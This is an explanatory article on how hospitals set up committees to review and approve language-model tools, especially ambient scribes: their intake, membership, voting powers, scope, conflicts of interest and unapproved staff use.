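# Hospital and company committees that approve language models before use

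## Why the institution using a model has to approve it

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in response to a prompt. Hospitals use LLMs to draft visit notes, summarise patient charts and answer messages, and companies and public agencies use them for letters, searches and reports. Many of these organisations now have an internal committee review such tools before staff or patients may use them. In *AI Governance in Health Systems*, a 2024 white paper from Duke University, Parker, Economou and Silcox define this work as reviewing individual AI tools so that a health system can use them "safely, responsibly, fairly, and effectively" with its own patients and within the law.

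Any one tool involves several parties. The developer trains the underlying model. The vendor sells a product built on a model, and may also be the developer. The institution is the hospital, company or agency that puts the tool into use; laws often call it the deployer. Hospitals usually also have to deal with the maker of their electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patient charts and delivers many AI tools.

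A proposed tool reaches the committee through intake, a form and first screening that place it in a risk tier. The tier determines how much review follows. The committee may then ask for local testing, which checks the tool on the institution's own cases, with its own staff and workflow. One kind of local testing is the silent run, in which the tool works on live cases but the people making decisions do not see its output. Conditional approval limits the users, the purpose or the duration, or requires monitoring. A version change, which is any later change to the model, the prompt or the product, can reopen the approval decision. Staff also use tools that no committee has reviewed, a practice often called shadow AI. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises clinicians to check that their organisation has approved a product before they use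 it.

### From the developer to the consulting room

An ambient scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. *Large Language Models in Surgery* (2026) calls this perhaps the most widely adopted use of LLMs in health records. It describes outside products, such as Abridge and DAX Copilot, that connect to the hospital's EHR, and scribes built by EHR companies, including Epic and Oracle.

OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, uses Epic's tool for drafting notes from recorded visits. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, by two of its cardiologists (Meijer and de Jong, 2026), describes how a visit works. The doctor opens the chart on the desktop, asks the patient for permission and taps a phone, which serves only as a microphone. When the visit ends, the phone uploads the recording, and 15 to 60 seconds later a draft note appears in the chart, sometimes with suggested orders. The doctor reads,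 corrects and signs it. The system deletes the audio after a week.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains to clinicians the several steps that turn a phone recording into a draft note. Speech recognition converts the sound into the most likely sequence of words. Further processing works out who said what. An LLM then writes the note piece by piece, guided by the transcript and by instructions about format. Each step works only from the previous step's output, so an early mistake carries forward. If the software attributes a doctor's question to the patient, the note may record, in fluent prose, a symptom the patient never mentioned.

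Different companies handle different steps. According to an Epic spokesperson in Digital Health News' *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025), Epic captures the audio through its own apps, Microsoft supplies transcription, speaker separation and some components of the note, and Epic assembles the final text. Neither that report nor the Amsterdam cardiologists' article names the language model that does the writing.

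For some other scribes, the model's developer is publicly known. OpenAI (2026) lists the scribe vendors Abridge and Ambience among the users of its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. A developer in this position knows how it trained the model and can alter it. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians across 60 countries have reviewed over 600,000 outputs, and that their feedback has shaped training. But while training and testing the model, the developer doesn't have the microphone on a particular desk or the template that a particular clinic prefers.

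The vendor picks the models, writes the prompts and decides when to replace either. Abridge uses both its own models and models from outside developers. *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, 2026) describes how the company compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2 in its decision-support product before adopting the newer model, using scoring guides written by physicians. GPT-5.5 scored 25% higher, in relative terms, on clinical quality, and its answers were 30% shorter. Abridge was a launch partner and published these figures on launch day, but the procedure is sensible. Microsoft does something similar with its scribe, Dragon Copilot, putting new models into production after A/B tests against the current ones, according to its *Transparency whitepaper*. The whitepaper mentions no step at which the customer hospital agrees to the change.

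The hospital sees the drafts, the charts and the complaints. It can edit templates and prompts, decide who gets access and require training. Cleveland Clinic used these controls when it brought Ambience's scribe to more than 4,000 clinicians in four months. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), which Ambience employees co-wrote, reports that clinicians had to complete training before they got the tool, and that the complex specialties for which the vendor was still tuning its models came last. But a hospital has no access to the model itself. Some vendors will run their product inside the hospital's own computing environment, but *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) notes that even then the models, prompts and updates remain closed to independent audit. The safety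 assessment in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) faced the same restriction and had to rely on judging the output.

Vaid and her co-authors are from Alberta Health Services, a Canadian public health system that is an exception because it built its own scribe and so does the vendor's job as well as its own. In the pilot, 197 emergency physicians used the tool for 21,548 sessions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o writing the notes. The service now relies mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, a change that Vaid and colleagues describe as a matter of configuration. Alberta at least knows that the model changed and that its pilot data describe a system that used a different one.

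The last party is the user, the only one who both heard the conversation and reads the draft. At OLVG, the scribe wrote the stomach drug *pantoprazole* as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient was having no fun. When a cardiology patient talked about a past cancer, the draft advised the patient to continue chemotherapy.

### What the developer's tests leave open

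A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and a good score is weaker evidence of how a model will perform in use than it seems. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) analyses a randomised trial in which people consulted LLMs about medical scenarios. The models alone named the right condition 95% of the time when given the full case in one clean prompt. When participants used the same models in conversation, the figure was 34%, no better than for participants without an LLM.

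Raman and colleagues then tried to find what caused the 61-point loss. Replacing the physicians' prompts with ones patients had written lowered accuracy to 83%, and letting the exchange run over several turns lowered it to 64%. A better benchmark could have caught these two losses, which total 31 points, because they show up in the text of the conversations. The other 30 points were lost between the model's answer and the person's decision, a step that no benchmark records. Raman and colleagues caution that the split between the first two losses depends on the order of the steps, and that the numbers may not carry over to other settings. A trained doctor using a scribe is a different setting, but there too a person decides what to keep from the model's draft, and the result affects the patient.

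Part of that gap comes from differences between patient populations. Kuhn cites work on home-health visits in which speech recognition did worse for Black patients than for White patients. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports a comparison over 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe's notes matched those of human scribes for adults but fell short for children. A hospital with a large children's emergency department would learn little from the overall average. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England asks organisations buying a product to confirm that it works for users and patients with different accents.

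How well a model works also depends on the institution's record system. Epic's scribe can read the chart, so when a patient says "diuretic" it can fill in furosemide and the dose from the medication list, which helps only if the list is right. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Making shiny objects illuminating*, warn that differences in how institutions enter data, code diagnoses and write notes can degrade a model's performance over time. Alberta's scribe has no link to the chart, so physicians paste the note in by hand, a step that NHS England regards as a source of errors.

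Every vendor's safety case relies on a clinician reviewing the draft, and how carefully clinicians review depends on the workplace. Meijer and de Jong admit that specialists at their hospital tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and that they found the same habit unsafe with AI drafts. In a simulated test of five scribes that Kuhn cites, roughly three-quarters of all errors were omissions, which a quick scan misses because nothing on the page shows that a sentence is missing.

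How a model is used can change after an institution buys it. Microsoft states that Dragon Copilot is not a medical device or a substitute for clinical judgment, and it filters out requests for clinical decisions. But NHS England warns that users can unintentionally take a scribe beyond its intended purpose by giving it free-text instructions. Vendors also add features. The version of Epic's scribe released in February 2026 drafts the note and queues orders from the conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. A tool that takes actions in other systems, such as placing an order, is an agent, and a scribe that queues orders for a doctor to sign is close to being one. A committee that approved a tool for writing notes might not have approved one that also queues orders.

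Some tests, such as how well a model handles long conversations or patients' own wording, could be done once for everybody by a developer or a national body, and repeating them at hundreds of hospitals is a waste. England has a registry of scribe suppliers and their evidence, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that the paperwork is complete and endorses none of them. Vendors don't fill this gap either. Microsoft advises buyers to pilot its product on a diverse sample of their own visits, and warns that accuracy may vary and is not guaranteed. Developers sometimes produce evidence from live care, as OpenAI did with the health provider Penda Health, where an LLM assistant reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Such a study is much better evidence than a benchmark, but its results describe Penda's clinics and may not hold elsewhere.

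### Older committees and the limits of the comparison

Institutions were approving things before use long before LLMs, so the people who designed reviews for AI had older processes to copy. Some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues studied trained their existing software reviewers to ask about AI, others set up a separate process, and some did a bit of both.

The precedent people mention most is the drug formulary committee, which decides which medicines a hospital stocks and approves. Parrish (2018), in *Lecture 2—What Is a Formulary, Anyway?*, says that pharmacists, physicians, nurses and administrators sit on the committee. The University of California, San Francisco's *Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* bases additions to the formulary on the strength of the scientific evidence and current standards of practice, after a review of benefits and risks. *Risk and liability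 in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026) proposes a similar "AI formulary", which would vet models, monitor them continuously and remove those that underperform.

Trial evidence for a drug applies in the hospital because the tablet on the ward has the same contents as the tablet in the trial, whereas a vendor can change the model inside a scribe. At UCSF, pharmacists may substitute a generic or similar medicine when it is clinically appropriate and written guidelines authorise it. A vendor that changes a scribe's model is making a similar substitution, usually without a hospital guideline that authorises it. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (2026) therefore recommends that institutions record which version they are running, evaluate the effect of updates, and test a tool in the workflows and patient populations where it will operate.

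A research ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) approves studies on people. It judges the risks, expected benefits and consent process set out in a written protocol. Hospitals have had to separate its work from the AI committee's. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) explain in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* that at UW Health in Wisconsin, the board reviews AI applications meant for research and the committee reviews those meant to improve care. Alberta's scribe needed ethics approval for the study of it, a separate approval for the user survey, and governance and privacy review before deployment. The comparison with ethics review is weaker once a scribe is in routine use, because that use has no end date and the people who change the scribe work for another company. A study has an end date, and researchers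 must go back to the board to change its protocol.

The clinical decision support committee approves the alerts and reminders inside the EHR. Its evidence is largely counts of how often an alert appears and how often clinicians act on it. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* (Feldman, Szerencsy and colleagues, 2021) reports that when NYU Langone Health in New York moved most outpatient visits to video in 2020, 10 of its 40 most frequent alerts stopped appearing as they should. Clinicians acted on about 5% of alerts in video visits, against 8.3% in the office. Many of these 10 alerts were set to appear only in certain types of visit, so the team added video visits to the list. The alerts stopped working properly because care had changed, even though the software had not, which is as good an argument for local review as any in the LLM literature. But an alert is a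 rule that staff can open and read, and its count drops when it breaks. An AI scribe produces a note every time it is used, so the number of notes would stay the same even if their quality fell.

A bank's model validation unit checks quantitative models, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, before the bank relies on them. Its staff work independently of the model's builders, examine the data and the method, and compare past predictions with what borrowers went on to do. That approach suits predictive AI, which outputs a risk score or a class rather than text. A hospital, for example, can compare sepsis alerts with the list of patients who developed sepsis. But when a language model drafts a note from a recording of a visit, there is no later event to compare the note with. The same recording can yield two quite different notes that are both right, so reviewers have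 to agree on what counts as an error before they can measure how often errors occur.

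## Setting up a hospital committee: members, powers and reporting line

UW Health in Wisconsin formed a separate workgroup for each of its first predictive tools. Doctors, nurses, data scientists and IT staff in each group tested the tool on local patients and worked out how it would fit into care. The workgroups knew their own tools well, but nobody oversaw all the tools or kept the standards consistent. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* recounts how the health system then created a Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee as the single point of entry for new clinical models. The committee writes the common principles and appoints a sub-committee for each application. The sub-committee does the detailed review, reports back to the committee and keeps meeting after the tool goes live.

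Yale New Haven Health, which runs hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, added AI to a review process it already had. Its chief digital health officer, Lee Schwamm, saw no point in running two parallel structures, because about 15% of the system's digital health applications openly used AI at the time and he thought the figure could be 60% a year later (Cheney, 2025, *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance*). Yale created an AI implementation advisory committee within its digital governance. Proposals the committee supports move on to deployment, and it sends others back for refinement or declines them.

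By 2022 the UW Health committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. Liao and colleagues doubt they could have justified a committee before they had several tools to oversee, and they would again build one gradually. A hospital starting now has less time to do this, because AI features arrive in updates to software it already uses.

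### What the national guidance asks for

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a network of more than 3,000 organisations, including health systems, start-ups and patient advocacy groups. They ask hospitals for written policies and a formal governance structure, which need not be a separate team, in their joint guidance of September 2025, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. One or more designated people with technology expertise, ideally in AI, should lead the work, and the board should receive regular updates on AI use and its outcomes. Suggested members come from executive leadership, ethics and compliance, IT, safety reporting, clinical care and cybersecurity, and should include people who reflect the needs of those affected, such as staff and patients.

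The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance doesn't cover how a committee should vote, whether it can stop a tool, or what a member with a stake in the tool should do. A hospital could therefore follow the guidance whether its committee can block purchases or only discuss them.

CHAI published eight playbooks in May 2026 to make the guidance easier to apply. According to CHAI (2026), more than 150 people took part in the workshops and working groups behind them. One playbook covers organisational structure and includes a table of roles and responsibilities. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide deck for health centres in New York, lists the playbook's first steps: appoint an AI governance lead or chief AI officer, form a committee from several departments, create a formal intake process, and define escalation and override paths. An escalation path sets out who settles disputes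 that the committee can't, and an override path sets out who may set aside the committee's decision.

In a 2026 Doximity survey cited by Healthcare Dive, only 8% of physicians said that AI decision-making at their organisation was clear and that they understood its policies. In *AI Governance*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) also calls for clear escalation paths for harm, so that a clinician who finds a dangerous error knows whom to tell.

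### Who sits on the committee

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, publishes its full *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, which gives nine units a vote: physician, nursing, pathology and radiology informatics (four separate units); the chief medical office; the innovation office; ethics; IT; and quality. Staff from pharmacy, research and billing, among others, take part without a vote. The hospital's lawyers, compliance staff and patient-experience office attend as guests when the committee needs them.

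Yale's committee leans further towards technology and data. Its members include the chief information officer; the heads of health information, research information, data analytics and quality; the vice president of clinical applications; and experts who develop and implement AI tools. The list in Cheney has no nurse, lawyer or ethicist, though it may be incomplete. UW Health's committee includes staff from the diversity office and a law professor with expertise in ethics, and it keeps in touch with the hospital's bioethicists.

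A case from a small Vermont hospital shows why a committee should include someone whose job is to ask about ethics. In early 2025, North Country Hospital was considering an ambient scribe. Patients already gave consent for a human scribe, but physicians were unsure whether that consent covered software that stored recordings on a vendor's servers. According to Batchelder and Dale's *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, the hospital's ethics committee recommended telling patients about the tool and obtaining their consent, and proposed a permanent AI committee. A committee of technology managers could have checked the scribe's accuracy and security without noticing the consent problem. North Country's AI committee now includes clinicians, IT and informatics staff, operations, compliance and ethics. Some members are enthusiastic about AI and others had barely used it. Batchelder and Dale value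 the newcomers for their basic questions about what could go wrong. Dale co-chairs the committee and Batchelder is a consultant whose firm sponsored the article, so they are unlikely to dwell on the committee's failures.

Committees vary in size. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance, according to *Avoiding Missteps*, an article from the American Hospital Association (AHA). Parker and colleagues found health systems with governance teams of only one to three people. Such teams sometimes relied on the performance figures that developers reported and concentrated on IT integration, privacy and law. They judged local performance from informal pilots or after the tool was in use, so they would find out late if a scribe did badly with their hospital's patients.

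### Seats for nurses and patients

Nurses are the largest group of health workers and often the last people to act on a tool's output. They also enter much of the data in the chart, so they know which fields are reliable and which ones staff fill in carelessly. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for including nurses in its criticism of the National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for AI, which calls for clinicians on oversight teams but doesn't name nurses. A UCLA nurse who worked on CHAI's playbooks recalls in its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that the group made sure to name nurses explicitly, because otherwise nobody could assume their view would be represented.

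The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Cary and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have compared tools designed with and without nurses. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used predictive tool that did poorly when outside researchers tested it, as an example of what happens when a tool doesn't reflect the realities of front-line work. But a statistician with local data could have found that fault without a nurse's help. An example from Intermountain Health, in Salt Lake City, supports the argument better. According to AHA, a nurse there wrote that housekeeping staff had prepared a room for the next patient, and an AI tool summarised this as the care team having "cleaned the patient". A nurse would see at once what had gone wrong, and could probably predict which other notes would confuse the tool.

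A ward nurse needs time away from patients to serve on the committee. Michigan Medicine expects members to attend a 90-minute meeting each month and do further work between meetings, and it considers replacing anyone who misses four meetings in a year. An informatics nurse can fit this in more easily than a nurse who works shifts. Cary and colleagues therefore ask for protected time, funded training and access to the model's inputs and outputs. Without these, a nurse may be listed in the committee's charter but have no part in its decisions.

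Patients are harder to include. Many of the health systems that Parker and colleagues studied wanted to involve patients but faced legal and practical obstacles to showing the full review to people who weren't employees. They also struggled to find patients who knew enough about AI, or to train those who didn't. Some brought in ethics professionals who study patients' opinions, and others consulted existing patient committees. An ethicist employed by the hospital is a weak substitute for a patient, but a patient committee can discuss whether people want to know that software is recording them, or how they should be able to refuse, without seeing a vendor's confidential documents. These questions matter a good deal for a scribe, and patients can answer them better than the approval committee can.

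### Who chairs, and who hears the committee's advice

Schwamm, Yale's chief digital health officer, chairs its committee. A senior chair can get decisions carried out, but someone in that job also has a professional interest in seeing digital tools adopted. At Community Health Network, the chair is less senior than some of the members. HealthLeaders reports that the director of AI and data governance leads a committee that includes the chief financial officer, the chief information officer and the chief physician executive. The director probably knows the tools better than the other members do, but may find it hard to turn down a project that the chief financial officer wants.

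The chair also matters at Michigan Medicine because all requests go first to the two co-chairs. They meet the requester, look for duplicates, check whether suitable data exist for testing, and find out whether a current vendor already offers something similar. They then present their findings to the members, who will depend heavily on that presentation because the committee meets for only 90 minutes a month.

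UW Health's committee reports to existing clinical and informatics leaders in both the university and the health system. Michigan's reports to the IT operations committee when a decision needs money or staff, and a higher IT committee charters both committees. An advantage of reporting through IT is that most tools need IT staff to connect them to the EHR, and those staff can refuse. A disadvantage is that patient safety concerns go to people who mainly manage software projects. North Country sends AI matters up through its executive, clinical and board channels, which gives doctors more than one way to raise an objection with senior leaders.

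### What falls within its scope

UW Health's committee oversees AI that affects clinical care, including models that predict how long patients will stay or how many beds the hospital will need. It excludes models with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. It may also exclude AI inside a device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is well known. Software that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease is one example.

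Other hospitals review a different range of tools. UCSF Health reviews all AI tools that affect care or operations before use. Some of the health systems in Parker and colleagues reviewed only machine-learning tools, or only tools for the whole enterprise, and some reviewed clinical tools in depth but only registered business tools. A wide scope catches more but also fills the agenda with scheduling software. North Country handles this with a fast track for administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis or other decisions about patients.

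Liao and colleagues admit that their committee may not know about AI that comes as part of a broader product, though it reliably sees tools that UW Health builds or that vendors market as algorithms. This gap has grown since they wrote, because many LLM features reach hospitals as part of broader products. Even a clear rule about which tools the committee covers would not ensure that it hears about all of them.

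The committee's five guiding principles also date from predictive AI:

- Evaluation uses UW Health's own production data, and clinicians review the results.
- Reviewers consider statistical accuracy as well as practical effects, such as the number of alarms, fairness, cost and patients' health.
- The output follows the "five rights" of decision support (the right information, to the right person, in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time) and leads to an intervention where possible.
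- Monitoring continues after launch, with criteria for re-evaluation.
- The ethical principles of autonomy, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence apply at every stage.

Most of this also applies to an ambient scribe, but the statistical measures don't, because there is no later event to compare a visit note with. A committee that inherits principles like these has to write new measures for text before it can apply the principles to an LLM.

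### How it votes, and whether the vote binds anyone

At Michigan, endorsing a tool requires the unanimous approval of the voting members present, and at least six of the nine units must attend. Any unit that attends, such as ethics, can therefore block a tool on its own. Under the charter, units should make sure that someone attends, but the other six could still endorse a tool if nursing informatics, ethics and quality were all absent.

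NRC Health's *AI Task Force Charter Template* (2024) lets the hospital choose between consensus and a majority vote, and advises it to write down how to escalate unresolved disputes. Majority voting is faster, but on most of these committees the technical and informatics staff could outvote the only nurse or ethicist, whom hospitals add for a different point of view. A hospital that chooses majority voting could let certain members, such as the ethicist, refer a decision to the body the committee reports to when they are outvoted.

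Any of these votes may be only advisory. Parker and colleagues found three arrangements for the final decision. Some health systems leave it to the person whose budget pays for the tool, some to the review team or a larger governance group, and others to executive leaders who receive the team's recommendation. NRC Health's template also has the task force make a recommendation to the executives and governing bodies, who decide.

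Hospitals have good reasons to leave the final decision to executives, who are responsible for the hospital's money and legal exposure and can weigh an AI scribe against a new scanner, which an AI committee can't. But the committee may object to a tool the executives want. According to Parker and colleagues, the decision-makers may then declare the tool a high priority and have the committee work with the developer or the tool's internal owner to reduce the risks it identified. Sometimes this produces a safer tool. But if every refusal is handled this way, the committee can't stop a tool whose risks it can't fix.

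CommonSpirit's committee has more power. It dropped the vendor of the hospital system's ambient scribe during a contract renegotiation because the vendor couldn't meet its requirements on the use of patient data. The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI in all, according to AHA, while CommonSpirit's dashboard tracks 260 active tools. AHA concludes that governance requires the power to refuse. That is fair, but the number of refusals doesn't show whether the committee refused the right things.

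Whether a committee's advice works as a veto depends on what a tool needs from the rest of the hospital. Michigan's committee formally makes recommendations, and under its charter sponsors "should seek" its endorsement. But the IT department looks for that endorsement before it commits resources, so a scribe that needs a connection to the EHR can hardly proceed without it. The committee has much less power over a department that buys a web-based writing tool from its own budget, because the tool doesn't need that connection. UCI Health in California partly closes this gap by starting every AI proposal with a procurement review (Becker's Hospital Review, *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*). The review catches tools that cost money even if they need nothing from IT.

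As a middle course, a hospital could follow CHAI's advice to define override paths by letting the committee's refusal stand unless one named executive overrules it in writing and tells the board why. The executive would keep the final say and would be accountable for the decision if the tool later harmed someone.

### The verdicts

Few hospitals publish a full list of the decisions their committee can make. Yale's can advance a proposal, send it back or decline it. Michigan's can endorse or defer, and North Country's can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, with a written summary. Including those used at other hospitals, there are six possible decisions. The last column below applies to an advisory committee, since a committee whose decisions are binding answers only to whichever body its charter places above it.

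| Verdict | What happens next | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The tool moves to deployment, though the sponsor may still have to find funding and IT staff. | The budget holder or IT leaders, by withholding money or staff |
| Approve with conditions | Use begins within set limits or with required monitoring. | Executives, by waiving a condition |
| Pilot | A small group uses the tool, or it runs silently, and the committee then decides again. | Executives, by expanding the tool before the second decision |
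| Send back or defer | The sponsor answers questions or changes the proposal. | Executives, by taking the proposal out of the committee's hands |
| Refuse | The project stops, unless someone above the committee revives it. | The budget holder or executive leaders |
| Withdraw | The hospital switches off a tool already in use. | Whoever has the final say on retiring tools, by keeping it on |

Before deciding whether clinicians should see a new model's output, Michigan's committee can ask for the model to run in the background for six months. This is useful for a risk score, but testing a scribe this way requires clinicians to read notes that nobody will use, and few have the time.

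Michigan and North Country both list deferral as a possible decision where another committee might list refusal. A sponsor may therefore be told "not yet" about a tool that the committee never intends to support. An explicit refusal, with reasons, lets the sponsor stop work or take the case to more senior leaders, although Michigan's charter sets out no appeal process.

A hospital may withdraw a tool because it no longer needs it, even if the tool has not failed. UW Health retired a model that predicted busy days in an emergency department and helped managers decide when to call in another doctor. As patient numbers rose, the hospital increased its daily staffing and no longer needed the extra shift. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for cases like this and classify removal because of errors separately. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a sub-committee's duties include removing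 capabilities that staff no longer find useful, according to VUMC's *Artificial Intelligence Technology (AIT) Sub-Committee*.

### One committee or several, new or old

A single committee applies one standard to every tool that reaches it, but tools have to wait for review, and its members can't know enough about radiology, billing and emergency medicine to judge tools in all of them. To address this, UW Health sets principles centrally and sends the detailed work to sub-committees. Mass General Brigham in Boston also has a steering committee of senior leaders with working groups beneath it. At another organisation that TechTarget describes, the top committee meets quarterly while those below it meet as often as weekly. Quarterly meetings are enough for setting policy but would be far too slow for approving an AI scribe's new features.

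Very large systems sometimes leave decisions to regions or sites. In some that Parker and colleagues studied, a central team handled privacy and legal questions while local teams judged performance and fit with clinical work. Local teams know their own patients and staff, but two hospitals in the same system may both test the same product, or reach opposite conclusions because they used different standards. Several large systems told the researchers that they were working on communication between sites to avoid repeating work.

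Organisations disagree about whether to create a new committee at all. Leaders at UC San Diego Health want to end "AI exceptionalism" and govern AI as they govern everything else, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How UC San Diego Health is making AI a core operating model*, an article sponsored by the vendor Nabla. CHCANYS's *CHC Model Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows community health centres to use an existing IT or compliance committee. A clinic with only a few managers has little alternative. If most new software contains some AI, as Schwamm expects at Yale, a separate committee would duplicate the ordinary software review.

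An existing committee may review AI tools as it reviews other technology and miss the problems particular to AI. Schwamm contrasts these tools with an electrocardiogram machine, which gives consistent and predictable output once connected to a patient. A software committee used to checking security and compatibility might approve a scribe without asking how often it leaves out a symptom. Parker and colleagues note that a hospital that extends an existing committee may need to add a reviewer with technical knowledge of AI, as well as train its current reviewers. With that addition, extending an existing committee seems the better choice for most small hospitals. A large system with dozens of clinical tools has more reason to set up a separate committee, provided that staff don't have to submit the same proposal to both.

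### A committee or a named executive

Intermountain, with 33 hospitals and more than 400 clinics, has no standalone AI committee. Its chief executive wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, which makes it hard for any of them to leave AI to the others. Below the board, teams for each area of work evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects, and aim to go from idea to decision within 30 days. But the teams judge projects they will carry out themselves, and the 30-day target gives them little reason to look for problems that would take longer to investigate.

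A committee of 25 people can approve a tool without any one of them feeling responsible for it. According to the American Medical Association's (AMA's) *Adopting health AI in your organization?*, the AMA toolkit puts executive accountability first and the working group second. The Joint Commission and CHAI also ask for a designated leader. But a chief AI officer who answers for every tool can't follow hundreds of them closely, and a small hospital is unlikely to have such an officer.

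North Country, which has no chief AI officer, combines the two approaches. The committee reviews the tool, and a business owner named on the request form must report the tool's results back to the committee. Some of the systems described by Parker and colleagues also require a named person to monitor each tool. The manager who asked for the tool is the obvious candidate, but is also the person least likely to report that it wasted money. The committee can reduce this problem by choosing the measures before launch, as Schwamm recommends for clinical AI, so that the owner can't later pick the ones that look best.

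### Members with an interest in the tool

The people who understand an AI tool best are often those who built it or hope to sell it. Yale's committee includes developers, and the health system uses some AI tools it built itself, including some that read electrocardiograms. UW Health values its committee's links to the university, whose researchers bring both expertise and models they would like the hospital to use. These arrangements are not improper, but a researcher may gain a publication, a promotion or a share in a company when the hospital approves a model.

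The interest need not be financial. An executive who persuaded the board to buy a scribe may resist evidence that it omits symptoms. Where the budget holder makes the final decision, the person who chose the product may also judge the committee's objections to it. An interest can also bias a member against a tool. Under Michigan's unanimity rule, a member whose own department is developing a rival model could block an outside product alone. The charter has no rule on when members must stand aside. Neither Cheney nor Liao and colleagues report a case where a member's interest changed a decision, but such a case would be hard to spot unless members had to declare their interests first.

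National guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI leaves conflicts of interest out of its advice on committees. CHAI also has commercial ties of its own. Its members include start-ups and established companies, and it intends the playbooks to guide partner companies that offer AI governance platforms to hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that federal officials have instead attacked CHAI on the grounds that it would stifle health technology start-ups.

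Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave some committees without anyone who could explain how a model works. Michigan's charter already allows for non-voting members and guests. A developer could attend as either, present the tool and answer questions, then leave before the vote. The same rule should cover a member with a competing product. It is harder to apply in a hospital where the only person who understands the technology built the tool. Such a hospital needs an outside reviewer, perhaps from a neighbouring health system with no stake in the result.

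## Finding every tool and sorting it by risk

New AI tools are easiest to notice when they are purchased, because a purchase needs a contract and a budget. At UCI Health, every AI proposal starts in procurement, and data scientists and AI researchers vet the written answers with IT staff before the committee sees the proposal, according to Becker's Hospital Review. *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product* (Dyrda, 2026) describes a single intake process that sorts every submission by risk before evaluation begins. But many tools reach staff without anyone submitting them.

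### Tools that arrive without a request

A vendor's update can add AI to software that the hospital approved years ago. North Country Hospital in Vermont will switch to Epic's record system in spring 2027, and Batchelder and Dale expect Epic to have released many more AI features for billing and clinical care by then. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026), which also covers the health system Nebraska Medicine, keeps AI inside an approved platform under AI governance. The people who normally oversee the platform may do the first review, and a new model or a new use "may require" another. Someone therefore has to decide each time whether another review is needed, and they can do so only if the vendor tells them about the change. UCI Health runs its own "second pass" on algorithms that come with its record system.

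The AI may also be in something the vendor bought. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that subcontractors, offshore development and open-source components make it hard to see what a product contains, and harder to coordinate a response when a model fails.

Staff can also build tools themselves. In *AI governance has to follow the work* (2026), Josephson cites an Oracle product manager who described how AI could help someone build an application in a day. Without buying anything, a clinic manager could write a script that sorts referrals. Hospitals review code and check vendors' contracts, but in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026), Pogorelec points out that code reviews cover only what staff submit and contract checks happen only if someone reports the connection.

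An employee's own chatbot account is even harder to find. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026), Petersson, Irgang and colleagues analysed physicians' written answers about AI at work. The unapproved tool they used was mainly ChatGPT, through personal accounts on private devices. A filter on the hospital's network won't catch a question typed on a private phone.

*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an AI note-taker that joined an Ontario hospital's online liver rounds in September 2024. It joined through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked at the hospital. An up-to-date invitation list would have prevented this, but an intake form would not, because nobody at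 the hospital had asked for the tool.

### How common unapproved use is

The most direct figure comes from a single hospital. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, surveyed all 70 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who looked after inpatients at a large academic hospital in August and September 2025. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool for this work, though that does not mean it had forbidden them. Of the 54 who answered, 36 (two-thirds) used AI in clinical practice. Even if none of the other 16 did, just over half of the group used it. Most of the users, 28, named OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool that is free to verified US professionals, and only four named ChatGPT. They typically used AI less than a quarter of the time, often for questions such as a drug's rare side effects. The result may not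 hold at other hospitals.

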